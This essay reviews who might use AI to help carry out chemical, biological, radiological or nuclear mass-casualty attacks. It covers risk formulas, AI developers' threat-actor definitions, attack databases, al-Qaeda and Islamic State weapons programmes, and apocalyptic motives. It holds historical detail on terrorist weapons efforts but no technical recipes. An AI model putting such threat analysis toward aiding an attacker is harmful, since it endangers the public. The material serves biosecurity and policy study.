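# Who would use AI to carry out a mass-casualty attack: threat actors and their motives

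## The kinds of actor and the steps from motive to attack

A mass-casualty attack is one meant to kill or injure very many people. Most such attackers have used guns, bombs, vehicles or fire, but governments have long worried that someone might use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Artificial intelligence has added to that worry. In 2023 a White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI could make CBRN weapons easier to develop, and the leading AI companies now run such tests on their own models. Most of the tests measure what a model can do, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that the danger also depends on the user's expertise, intent, and access to laboratories and materials.

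The four kinds of weapon make different demands on an attacker. A nuclear weapon needs material that states produce and guard. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a US National Academies report, which concluded that terrorists would need a state's complicity, the failure of its controls or the failure of the state itself. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It takes much less engineering, but is more likely to cause contamination, fear and expense than thousands of deaths. Chemical weapons poison people, and because a chemical does not multiply, the number of victims depends heavily on how much the attacker can make and deliver. Biological weapons use microbes, viruses or toxins from living things. A contagious agent could spread far beyond the place of release, so quantity matters less and skill matters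 more. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot easily write down. AI mainly supplies information and advice, so it should help most when attackers lack knowledge and least when they need a guarded material.

A threat actor is a person, group or state that might carry out an attack. Intent is the wish to cause a given kind of harm and the resolve to act on it. Capability is the knowledge, skill, materials, money and time that the attack requires. Uplift is how much AI increases an actor's chance of success compared with the other means available. A chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift.

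Chan and colleagues use the word more loosely, for AI's ability to perform complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise. The difference matters because someone can do better at a task without being more likely to complete an attack. In a 2026 study that Chan and colleagues review, novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on biosecurity-related computer tasks than novices with only the internet. However, in a randomized trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the trial is not conclusive evidence of how much current ones help with laboratory work.

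### Six kinds of actor

The table sorts possible attackers by what they typically want and what they typically have.

| Actor | Typical goal | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| States | Deterring, coercing or defeating rivals | Government budgets, permanent laboratories, trained staff |
| Terrorist organizations | Political change, for which they usually need supporters | Members, funds and sometimes territory, but little specialized science |
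| Apocalyptic groups | Hastening or surviving the end of the present world | Devoted members and their money, occasionally including scientists |
| Lone actors | Revenge, notoriety or an ideological cause | Their own savings, skills and spare time |
| Insiders | Settling a grievance, serving a cause or gaining personally | Trusted access to dangerous materials, equipment or knowledge |
| Criminals | Money, or the death of a chosen victim | Cash and illicit contacts, with little reason to kill at random |

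These categories overlap. A state may act through a proxy, an armed group that it supports and uses for its own ends, and an apocalyptic group may also have a political programme. Definitions also vary between authors, so any count of "lone" attackers depends on the definition used. In the strict sense, a lone actor has no accomplices and takes no direction from a group. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses "lone wolf" for anything up to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organization or a state. Its examples include Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist suspected of sending the anthrax letters of 2001, who would also be an insider in the typology above.

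There is also no agreed number of deaths that makes an attack a mass-casualty attack. Righetti, who is concerned with epidemics, sets the threshold at more than 10,000 deaths within three years. A study of poisonings that used this threshold would have no cases to count.

### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey and colleagues want to know whether wars outside the great powers raise the danger of catastrophic terrorism. To find out, they use a formula that is standard in risk assessment:

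Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try to carry out a catastrophic attack. The success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and severity is the amount of harm if it does. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm per year, which is an average over many possible years, most of which would contain no successful attack.

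For a study of motives the attempt rate is too coarse, because it lumps together several decisions. An actor must want mass death, must then choose a CBRN weapon over a gun or a bomb, and must persist through the months of work and failure that follow. The success rate divides as well, into having or acquiring the capability and escaping discovery until the attack. Written out, this gives:

Attempt rate = number of possible actors × share who want mass death × share of those who choose a CBRN weapon × share of those who persist

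Success rate = chance of reaching the needed capability × chance of escaping discovery

Each share applies only to the people who remain after the previous step. If any share is close to zero, the product of all the shares is too, so a large number of angry people does not by itself imply a large number of CBRN plots.

Where an "attempt" begins is partly a matter of convention. An analyst who counts from the first serious preparations will find more attempts and a lower success rate than one who counts only completed weapons. Either method can give the right result when the number of attempts is multiplied by the success rate, provided that both use the same definition of an attempt. Righetti instead starts with the number of people at each level of education, then estimates what share could make a virus, what share would be caught or stopped, and what share would try. Righetti estimates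 that fewer than one capable person in a million would try in any given year, even among people with laboratory doctorates. This figure is a judgement based on case studies and expert opinion, since there are far too few cases to measure it directly. The expected harm depends heavily on motive, because doubling the share who try would raise it exactly as much as doubling the number who are able.

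AI could affect any of these factors. Kempkey and colleagues judge it a "realistic possibility" that AI-assisted planning will raise the attempt rate and the success rate in the near term, and unlikely that it will raise severity. As AI advances, they expect increases in the first two to become "likely or probable" and an increase in severity to become a realistic possibility. They reason that interactive advice lets more people plan an attack, and plan it better, but that materials, construction and deployment remain obstacles. These probability terms express confidence only about the direction of change, so a "likely" increase might still be very small.

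How much AI raises an attacker's chance of success depends in part on how many steps the attack has. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the success rate by multiplying the probabilities of each stage, given that the earlier stages have succeeded. In an invented case with three stages, whose chances are 20 percent, 50 percent and 1 percent, the attacker succeeds one time in a thousand. If AI makes the first stage certain, the chance rises fivefold, to one in two hundred, but it can never exceed the 1 percent of the hardest stage. So AI can greatly increase the chance of success in relative terms and still leave success improbable, as long as the physical bottleneck remains. That bottleneck may not last. The paper warns that laboratory automation and automated DNA synthesis could turn some physical barriers into informational ones.

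*Danger Zone*, a primer on terrorism risk from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a study of nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008. Larger and more experienced groups killed more people in total because they attacked more often, but their individual attacks were no deadlier than those of small groups. It is doubtful whether this finding applies to CBRN weapons, because conventional attacks dominate such data and a small group can buy a rifle much more easily than it can build a laboratory.

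### How developers describe the attackers they fear

No one can assign values to these factors without specifying the actor. AI developers have to specify one, at least implicitly, whenever they test a model for misuse. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the wording of the frontier safety policies from all twelve developers that had published them by April 2026. In these policies, a company states which capabilities would lead it to add safeguards or hold back a model.

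AI companies vary widely in how they describe potential attackers. On CBRN weapons, Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert" and Google DeepMind to "low to medium resourced actors". OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and elsewhere refers simply to "terrorists". Anthropic distinguishes people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree from "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Meta's list ranges from small cells of low or moderate skill to a group with extensive resources. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor. The most specific description comes from the company Magic, which imagines a cyberattack by a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing.

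Zhang argues that most of these labels cannot guide a test. The policies seldom explain what makes someone an expert or how much money counts as well resourced, so two companies may think they are measuring the same risk when they have different people in mind. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, most need precision because they cannot recall a model after release. Yet DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major open-weight developers, have published little of this kind.

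Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson make a different objection in an article that almauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. They think AI companies concentrate too heavily on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect groups and states. The wording that Zhang collected only partly supports this, since Anthropic and Meta both mention well-resourced groups. The policies contain almost nothing about motive beyond words such as "malicious", "determined" and "terrorists".

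### Profiling an actor

Zhang proposes replacing the labels with six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. Technical sophistication is skill with AI systems themselves, and prior domain knowledge is expertise in the relevant science before any help from AI. Organizational capacity describes the human network, from one person or a handful to an institution of a hundred or more. Operational infrastructure is the equipment and facilities the actor can already use, and financial capacity is what the actor could still buy. The time horizon is how long the actor pursues the goal, including preparation.

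Zhang ties the tiers to data where possible. In one study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. Among 272 US terrorism cases with usable dates, a quarter took 20 days or less to plan and a quarter took 286 days or more. Zhang treats these figures as rough proxies, which seems right because they cover terrorism in general, and the few people who have pursued CBRN weapons may be quite different from other terrorists.

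Two hypothetical actors illustrate what the scheme adds. One is a wealthy group on the scale of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that spent roughly $69 million in 2026 dollars on its sarin programme. The other is a single person with no scientific training.

| Attribute | Well-funded group | Lone novice |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Builds its own tools around AI models | Types questions into a chatbot |
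| Prior domain knowledge | Scientists who can troubleshoot unaided | None, or general concepts only |
| Organizational capacity | Thirty to a hundred members under central command | One person |
| Operational infrastructure | Its own purpose-built facilities | Whatever the public can obtain |
| Financial capacity | More than $10 million | Less than $1,000 |
| Time horizon | More than six months | One week to one month |

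Almost every factor in the risk formula differs between the group and the novice, though a newspaper could call either "a terrorist". Groups like this are very rare, while people like the novice are much more common. The group's scientists might use AI to save time or to cover a neighbouring field, whereas the novice would depend on it for nearly everything and could not easily tell a good answer from a bad one. The group also has many members who might talk, while the novice may have told nobody. Researchers would learn little about the group from a test with undergraduate volunteers, or about the novice from a test with professional virologists.

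The profiles still depend on the judgment of the person filling them in. Zhang's example is a radicalized graduate researcher who has hardly used AI beyond consumer chatbots, but the accompanying code places this person in the tier for people who run their own models. More importantly, all six attributes describe capacity, and only the time horizon also relates to resolve. Zhang deliberately left out identity and affiliation. The scheme therefore helps with estimating the success rate but is of little use for explaining why anyone would make an attempt.

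### What the formula leaves out

Analysts can safely multiply the factors only if they account for how the factors depend on one another. Capability affects intent because people may not attempt what they believe to be impossible. Righetti accounts for this in a scenario where AI can coach people through laboratory work and planning. The estimated share who would try doubles among capable people with science degrees but stays the same among those with laboratory doctorates. Other dependencies can hinder an attack. A group that recruits specialists gains skill but also potential informants, and a longer project gives investigators more time.

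A related error comes from multiplying averages. Suppose that nine attempts in ten are crude, each with a 1 percent chance of success and ten deaths if it succeeds, and that the tenth is elaborate, with a 20 percent chance of success and a thousand deaths. The expected toll is about 20 deaths per attempt. An analyst who multiplies the average chance of success (2.9 percent) by the average severity of all attempts (109 deaths) will get about 3. The calculation is correct only when severity is averaged over successful attacks, most of which are elaborate in this example. Kempkey and colleagues define severity this way, but they acknowledge that they do not model interactions between their pathways and that a common cause, such as the spread of AI capabilities, may enter their assessment more than once.

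Unlike floods and earthquakes, attackers also respond to defences. If a government guards the target with the highest risk score, an attacker may choose another target, which makes the scores wrong. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that such formulas can misdirect spending on protection for reasons like this. Cox preferred models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. A committee of the US National Research Council went further and questioned whether analysts should assign probabilities to terrorist attacks at all. Ezell et al., in *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, defend probabilities within limits and recommend using several methods side by side.

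*Danger Zone* replies to the critics that attackers could exploit the defender's probabilities only if they knew them. This is not very convincing, since an attacker can see which building has guards without reading the risk assessment. The primer makes a stronger case against the alternative, game theory, which is the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. Game theory often assumes that both sides have complete information and act fully rationally. That is a strong assumption even for a government, and more so for a person who expects to die in the attack.

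## How rarely terrorist organizations have tried, and why

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, maintains a public database of CBRN plots and attacks by violent non-state actors, who range from lone individuals to insurgent armies. The database includes deliberate events that involve actual, planned or threatened violence by people whom no state directly controls. It excludes purely criminal cases.

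*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found 565 events in the database for 1990 to 2020, or about 18 a year worldwide.

| Weapon | Events | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 434 | 965 | 7,540 |
| Biological | 123 | 19 | 59 |
| Radiological | 57 | 0 | 50 |
| Nuclear | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The rows add up to more than 565 events because some plotters pursued several kinds of weapon. Tin and colleagues describe all the events as uses of CBRN weapons, which is misleading. Many were plots that the authorities stopped or the plotters dropped, and the nuclear events were attempts to acquire material.

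*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), START's own summary of a later version of the database, separates the two. By mid-2024 the database had grown to 593 events, of which 284, or 48 percent, were attacks or attempted attacks. More than four in five of these involved chemicals, and only 28 involved a biological agent. Since 2011 every biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, a poison that does not spread from person to person. The agents themselves are known to have killed people in only 65 attacks. They caused 546 known deaths over 35 years, about two for each of the 284 attacks and attempts. The earlier analysis by Tin and colleagues gave a much higher figure, 980, probably because it used total deaths, which would include people killed by the blast of a chemical bomb.

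Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks are a tiny share of all terrorism. *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) reports that 433 of the 181,691 incidents in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2017, or 0.24 percent, involved CBRN weapons. For biological attacks alone, *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) cites an estimate of 0.02 percent.

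Binder finds that events have generally declined since about 2000. Apart from a cluster that China reported for 1998, the three main surges in attacks since 1990 each reflected the activity of one group: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. No year since 2017 has had more than ten events. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place near an active insurgency, so a good part of what analysts call CBRN terrorism is irregular warfare, in which an armed group uses chemicals against soldiers as well as civilians.

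No attack in the database came anywhere near the 10,000 deaths that Righetti uses as a threshold. That record puts only a loose upper limit on how likely such an attack was. Even if the chance had been 8 percent every year, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of going 35 years without one. The record therefore rules out the view that a catastrophic attack should have been expected every few years, but it is too short to distinguish a yearly chance of 3 percent from one of 0.03 percent.

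### What the counts leave out

START's researchers work only from public sources, so they cannot count plots that governments stopped in secret or that the planners dropped without telling anyone. Binder thinks many people who carried out conventional attacks may have first considered a CBRN weapon. Reporting also varies by country. The United States accounts for 21 percent of all events, and Tin and colleagues warn that countries with established news media may be over-represented. China has 24 events in the database, but 22 of them are from 1998, when the government attributed them all to one group.

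Hoaxes also complicate a count of events, because START's criteria include threats of violence. Someone who mails harmless powder and calls it anthrax wants to frighten people, but may never have looked for a weapon or intended to carry out the threat. START's researchers classify each event by the agent the plotters wanted, even if they ended up with something else, which is more useful for studying intent than capability.

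Counts of bioterrorism attempts can differ by a factor of nine depending on the definitions used. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) counts three confirmed attempts to use biological agents against people in terrorist attacks, while Binder counts 28 since 1990. One reason for the difference is that the paper treats Aum's repeated efforts over several years as a single case.

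Event counts provide little information about how many deaths the plotters wanted, which is the largest gap for the study of mass-casualty attacks. NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, states that many of the cases in an earlier version of the database were probably attempts at mass destruction, but acknowledges that even in the cases closest to a true mass-destruction attack, either the perpetrators' intentions or the number of casualties is in doubt. Omitting secret plots makes the attempt rate look too low, while including threats and minor poisonings makes it look too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

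### Which organizations have tried

Several researchers have compared organizations that sought CBRN weapons with those that did not. Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer (2012) did so globally, using open-source data, in *Connections Can Be Toxic*. They found that groups were more likely to pursue these weapons if they had alliances with other groups and were based in authoritarian countries with fairly strong connections to the globalized world. They found no significant relationship with religious ideology, although earlier case studies had pointed to religious fanaticism.

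That study took a single snapshot of each organization, so it could not show whether a group's traits came before or after its pursuit of CBRN weapons. *Breaking taboos* improved on it by following 140 insurgent organizations year by year from 1998 to 2012. It used logistic regression to estimate how each trait, measured the year before, changed the probability that a group pursued or used CBRN weapons, holding the other traits constant. Alliances again mattered a great deal, with going from the fewest allies to the most raising the probability by about 25 percentage points. Groups in richer countries and in bloodier conflicts were also more likely to try.

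The more surprising predictor was an attack on a cultural heritage site, such as the Islamic State's destruction of the ruins at Palmyra. An organization that had no allies and had not attacked a heritage site had less than a 1 percent chance of CBRN activity in a given year. The chance was almost 6 percent for an organization that had attacked a heritage site but had no allies, and nearly 50 percent for one that had attacked a heritage site and had more than ten allies. Asal and colleagues take this as a sign that some groups value shock and breaking taboos for their own sake. The idea is plausible, but only eight groups in the data attacked heritage sites, so a few more cases could easily change the 50 percent figure.

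Researchers disagree about ideology. *CBRN Attack Perpetrators* (Ivanova and Sandler, 2007), as summarized in *Breaking taboos*, concluded that non-fundamentalist groups were as likely to carry out CBRN attacks as fundamentalist ones. It also found more incidents in wealthy, democratic countries and in those with more corruption. *Islamic Extremism and CBRN Terrorism*, however, used a different dataset and found that the strongest predictors of pursuit included an Islamic ideology and acting as an individual. The two results may conflict less directly than they seem to, since the studies in which Asal took part compared organizations and so included no lone actors. Islamists were behind 199 of the 593 events in START's database and ethnonationalists behind 126, but these counts don't settle the question because nobody can turn them into rates without knowing how many groups of each kind existed.

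### Why most organizations have not

The simplest explanation is that guns and bombs are good enough. Peter Bergen, a terrorism analyst at the think tank New America, compares two attacks in CTC Sentinel's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026). In 2016 Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot dead 49 people in an Orlando nightclub. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, although the man the FBI held responsible was a leading biological weapons researcher. Plotters often reach the same conclusion. Binder identifies 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves gave up, and at least 12 of them led to a conventional plot.

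Groups can also switch from conventional weapons to chemical ones. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plan and tried to bomb an aircraft instead. When that failed, it returned to chemicals, until the authorities intervened. More importantly, the explanation applies only to groups that can achieve their aims with conventional attacks, such as those that want to kill dozens of people rather than a hundred thousand.

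Another common argument is that terrorist organizations avoid CBRN weapons for fear of losing supporters. They generally need money, recruits and shelter from a wider population, which may accept a bomb in a barracks but not poison gas in a station. If this is right, CBRN pursuit should be more common among actors with few supporters to lose and among those already willing to offend. The findings on individuals and on heritage sites both fit this prediction. But ethnonationalist groups, which depend on a home population about as much as any other group does, carried out 56 of the 284 attacks. Many of these took place during civil wars, when the victims belonged to the other side and supporters may have minded less. Fear of losing support therefore probably does restrain these organizations, but less so as a conflict becomes more brutal.

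Fear of retaliation is harder to test, because the data do not show which groups it deterred. *Breaking taboos* found that neither state repression nor harsh counterinsurgency predicted whether a group would pursue CBRN weapons. The link with battle deaths suggests that groups already facing a government's full force have little further punishment to fear. Al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington in 2001 although a massive American response was foreseeable, so the prospect of retaliation did not deter its leaders from mass killing in general. They might still have feared a worse response to a CBRN attack.

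A failed project also wastes people and money. Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2017), in *Choose Your Weapon*, studied how more than 350 terrorist organizations chose between guns and bombs. Firearms are precise, and a group that wants to police territory needs them, but they expose the shooter to capture or death. Koehler-Derrick and Milton expected groups with few recruits to avoid firearms for this reason, and they found that a group's goals and size both affected its choice. They did not test CBRN weapons, but the same reasoning readily applies, since an organization with twenty members can hardly spare three of them for a year of laboratory work that will probably fail.

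Two findings weaken the extension. The theory fitted poorly for groups whose goals cross national borders, including al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, the organizations governments have feared most. If scarcity were the main obstacle, large organizations should also pursue CBRN weapons more often, but *Breaking taboos* found no significant effect of size, age or control of territory. Palestinian Islamic Jihad took up CBRN weapons in 2001 and later abandoned them, while the Popular Resistance Committees, a group of similar size and age operating in the same territories, never tried.

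A difference like this may come down to what leaders know and like. Most stick to methods they have seen work, and Bergen cites several analysts who say terrorists are good at adopting proven technology but seldom pioneer it. The effect of alliances fits this explanation, since an ally can pass on a method and the arguments for using it. But an ally can also supply materials and experts, and the statistics cannot separate these two kinds of help. If unfamiliarity is a large part of the obstacle, AI could reduce it by making an unknown method seem manageable, even without giving anyone a laboratory.

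Attempts are also rare because the work is difficult. Binder concludes that the people in START's databases generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and that sophisticated biological efforts are extremely uncommon. Jefferson and colleagues emphasize tacit knowledge, and argue that producing a dangerous organism is still a long way from having a weapon. The best evidence that skill matters comes from organizations whose leaders wanted CBRN weapons, because a lack of desire cannot explain those cases.

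### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction goes back to its years in Sudan in the early 1990s. Brookings (2016) argues that jihadists are more interested in such weapons than most terrorists are because they see violence as a sacred act that brings about massive change, rather than as a way to extract concessions. Osama bin Laden called acquiring these weapons a religious duty. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) reports that his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, oversaw the nuclear and biological work.

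The group looked for specialists, and in Afghanistan it recruited Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, and Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain who had studied in the United States. Harmouch reports that the two men set up a laboratory and obtained strains of anthrax before the American invasion of 2001 ended their work. Bin Laden also met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a scientist who had lost his post in Pakistan's nuclear programme because of his militant views. Bin Laden claimed to have the material for a bomb, and Mahmood showed him a sketch of one.

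Accounts differ on how close al-Qaeda came to having a weapon. Harmouch writes that it paid $1.5 million in Sudan for uranium that tested as genuine, and that without the invasion and Pakistani help it might have acquired or built a working nuclear device. Bergen considers bin Laden's claim about bomb material almost certainly false and thinks the group had very likely bought radioactive waste. Even genuine uranium is of little use for a bomb until it is enriched, which requires an industrial operation. Evidence uncovered in 2001 indicated that al-Qaeda's entire budget for such weapons was between $2,000 and $4,000. The leaders evidently wanted these weapons, but the scale of the programme suggests that they were exploring an option and had not yet committed much to it.

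After 2001 the effort continued as separate projects. Al-Qaeda assigned José Padilla to build a radiological bomb, but US agents arrested him in Chicago in 2002. In 2004 a network led by Abu Musab al-Zarqawi planned a large chemical attack in Jordan. Sufaat tried to restart his work in Malaysia, using a medical laboratory as a front. None of these projects produced a mass-casualty weapon.

Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda had both the ambition and the technical capability, and that intelligence services stopped it by closing laboratories, arresting specialists and killing leaders. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, says much the same. Morell is praising his own agency, and Harmouch runs a consultancy that advises governments on terrorism, so neither is disinterested. Binder provides some independent support, observing that the numbers of abandoned and foiled plots seem to follow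 changes in enforcement. Such pressure would explain why a programme stopped, but it does not show that the programme would otherwise have succeeded.

Harmouch also argues that the intent survives, and quotes recent publications by senior figures. A book by Abu Muhammad al-Masri, which al-Qaeda released in 2022 after his death, urges jihadists to acquire such weapons and to place skilled young people in good universities. In 2023 Saif al-Adel, the group's de facto leader, wrote that only possessing weapons of mass destruction could deter its enemies, and that using them would depend on what those enemies did. Bin Laden had said something similar in November 2001, when he claimed, falsely as far as is known, that al-Qaeda already had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

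These statements are weaker evidence than Harmouch suggests. A threat is easy to publish and frightens people whether or not the group is working on a weapon. Talk of deterrence also doesn't establish whether the group would use a weapon immediately, keep it to deter attacks, or merely enjoy the prestige of having it. Still, the group's leaders have recommended CBRN weapons in print for more than twenty years, so it has clearly not rejected them on moral grounds, and it would be unwise to assume that its threats are all bluffs.

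### The Islamic State

The Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, which set off a series of chlorine bombs between late 2006 and mid-2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that the explosions, not the chlorine, were killing people. American forces killed or captured many of the people involved, and the campaign ended.

Its successor, the Islamic State, had far greater means. At its height it fielded some 30,000 fighters, drew recruits from across the Muslim world, and taxed a population larger than New York City's. It used chlorine devices dozens of times against Iraqi and Kurdish forces. Between 2015 and 2017 it also made its own mustard agent for bombs and rockets, but the agent was relatively dilute and inferior to what armies had used in the First World War. Bergen concludes that even with its territory, money and recruits, the group could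 not create an effective programme.

*Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction* compares al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, and proposes that the use of CBRN weapons depends on a decision by the leadership, the acquisition of material, and technical capability. The Islamic State met all three conditions at a crude level and used crude weapons. Al-Qaeda's central leadership had made the decision but made little progress in acquiring material or developing the technical capability.

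The Islamic State was largely free of several restraints that might deter other groups. It did not fear outraging public opinion, since it filmed its own atrocities. It was already at war with a large coalition, and it could absorb losses. It used chemical weapons repeatedly, which suggests that these restraints do hold other groups back. But the results remained poor, so technical difficulty must be a separate obstacle. The test is imperfect because the coalition was attacking the group throughout, and its chemical programme might have improved if left alone. The group killed most of its victims with bullets and explosives, which were plentiful and more reliable than chemicals.

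### The dispute over intent

After Aum's sarin attack in 1995 and the attacks of September 2001, many officials and scholars came to see a CBRN catastrophe as inevitable. The terrorism analyst Brian Jenkins had once observed that terrorists wanted many people watching and few people dead. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism*, he later revised this, saying they now wanted both a large audience and many deaths. An official US commission predicted that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013.

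Jefferson and colleagues, writing a year after that deadline, list the belief that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks among five "myths" of biosecurity. By "myths" they mean misleading assumptions that shape policy but are not necessarily wholly false. They point out that officials had done little to analyze who the attackers would be or what they would want. They also argue that the three confirmed biological attacks were small and meant to cause panic and disruption: the Rajneeshee cult's food poisonings in Oregon, Aum's attempts in Japan and the anthrax letters. They report that most leading specialists consider a small-scale biological attack a real danger and a sophisticated large-scale one very unlikely.

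Jefferson and colleagues' argument about intent is seriously flawed because they infer the attackers' aims from the number of victims. The Rajneeshees did want people ill rather than dead, and the letters killed few people and came with a warning. But Aum sprayed what it believed to be anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. By Jefferson and colleagues' own account, nobody fell ill because the material and equipment were bad, so the lack of victims doesn't show how many deaths the cult would have welcomed. With only three cases, reclassifying one changes the picture considerably. Jefferson and colleagues are right, however, in their broader complaint that officials had assumed a desire for mass death without examining it, and had then treated each advance in biology as if it would bring an attack closer.

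Bergen draws a different conclusion from much the same history. The article describes how fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped lead the United States into a war in Iraq on false premises, and how little terrorists had managed to do with such weapons before or since. Bergen attributes their poor record to barriers that were too high. Artificial intelligence and synthetic biology may now lower those barriers, in which case past failures would be a bad guide to the future.

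Part of Bergen's evidence concerns skill. In a 2006 study of 79 jihadists involved in five major attacks, Bergen and Swati Pandey found that more than half had attended university and that every mastermind had a degree. Over half of those who attended had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering. Bergen also cites Antonia Juelich's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group that had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives after training from the Islamic State. In August 2026 Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, which the scientists then made in the laboratory. These viruses attack bacteria and are harmless to people.

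None of this quite amounts to a biological threat from terrorist groups. An engineer has a general aptitude for technical work but lacks a microbiologist's hands-on experience. Boko Haram used AI to get better at the kind of violence it already practised, which fits the view of terrorists as conservative adopters at least as well as it fits Bergen's warning. Bergen acknowledges that making new viruses is still highly complex and requires special laboratories. The article's weakest argument is that the present alarm is more credible because it comes from the heads of AI companies and not from politicians. These executives know what their models can do, but they have no special knowledge of what terrorists want, and their companies may benefit from a reputation for building powerful technology.

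Bergen is nevertheless right on the central point that a forecast which failed because the task was too hard could still come true once the task gets easier. Jefferson and colleagues' technical objections date from 2014 and would need checking against current tools, but their doubts about motive do not depend on technology. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Bergen says little about how many groups would want to cause an epidemic and Jefferson and colleagues never show that none would.

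### Why rarity does not settle it

If five of a thousand armed groups attempt a catastrophic attack over some period, only ten may have wanted to, with half of those having the means, or five hundred may have wanted to, with one in a hundred of those having the means. The number of attempts alone is not enough to determine which is true. But if a new technology gave every group the means, the number of attempts would rise to ten in the first case and five hundred in the second.

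Capability also affects intent. A leader who has never seriously considered a biological weapon might do so if an expert, or a chatbot, made it look feasible. If so, groups showed little interest in the past partly because these weapons were hard to make, and a survey of what they wanted in 2010 would understate what they might want later.

Tin and colleagues note that simple chemical attacks require no more than university-level knowledge of chemistry, and sometimes less. Thousands of armed groups and violent individuals could have carried one out, yet hardly any did. The main reason these simple attacks are rare must be that attackers preferred other methods, so better technical advice should change little.

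For weapons that could kill tens of thousands, the record is far less informative. Almost no organization outside governments has had the ability to use them, so almost none has had the chance to decline. A few groups, most notably Aum and al-Qaeda, tried in earnest and failed. Their attempts show that some organizations want such weapons, but we can't estimate from them how many others would try if success looked likely. The best evidence on that comes from people who already have the skill. Righetti tries to work from this group, estimating that fewer than one capable person in a million would try in a given year. If that figure is even roughly right, the desire is rare as well as the ability. But it is based on people who became scientists for other reasons, whereas a terrorist group that acquired the same skill through AI would have sought it in order to kill.

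## Apocalyptic and anti-human motives for mass killing

Fear of losing supporters restrains terrorist organizations only because they want something from people who will survive the attack. Someone who believes that the world is about to end, or that it should, doesn't need public support. The threat of retaliation also deters people much less if they expect to die soon or to be reborn somewhere better. Anyone who wants to kill nearly everyone would need something other than guns and bombs. Such attackers still face technical difficulties, which grow with the number of people they hope to kill.

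Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, tests for these motives with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth has access to a "doomsday button" that would kill all human beings. Anyone who deliberately pressed it would have to place no value on their own survival and want everyone else dead too. Torres calls this deliberate killing of all human beings "true omnicide". The test rules out nearly all states and political terrorists. North Korea and al-Qaeda want to change the world rather than kill everyone in it, and even a suicide bomber usually dies so that a group can survive. The requirements are looser for someone who wants only to cripple civilization permanently, since that person might hope to survive the collapse.

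Asking who would press the button measures desire but not effort. A person in despair might press it one night and feel differently a week later, whereas building a weapon takes months or years of steady work. People who would press the button must therefore far outnumber those who would persist in building a weapon. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity, but their claim covers only desire.

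### Four motives

Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three kinds of ideology that could lead a group to seek the end of humanity or of civilization. Some believers think a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Some extreme environmentalists want to remove humans for the sake of other species. Others hold a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about reducing suffering, not increasing happiness. The table divides the first two differently because it matters greatly whether the attackers intend anyone to survive.

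| Motive | Intended survivors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing on a prophesied end | The believers, in this world or another | Aum Shinrikyo |
| Killing most people in order to rebuild | A chosen few | R.I.S.E. |
| Ending human life to spare nature | Other species only | The manifesto of the Gaia Liberation Front |
| Ending life to prevent suffering | Nobody | The Palm Springs bomber, in part |

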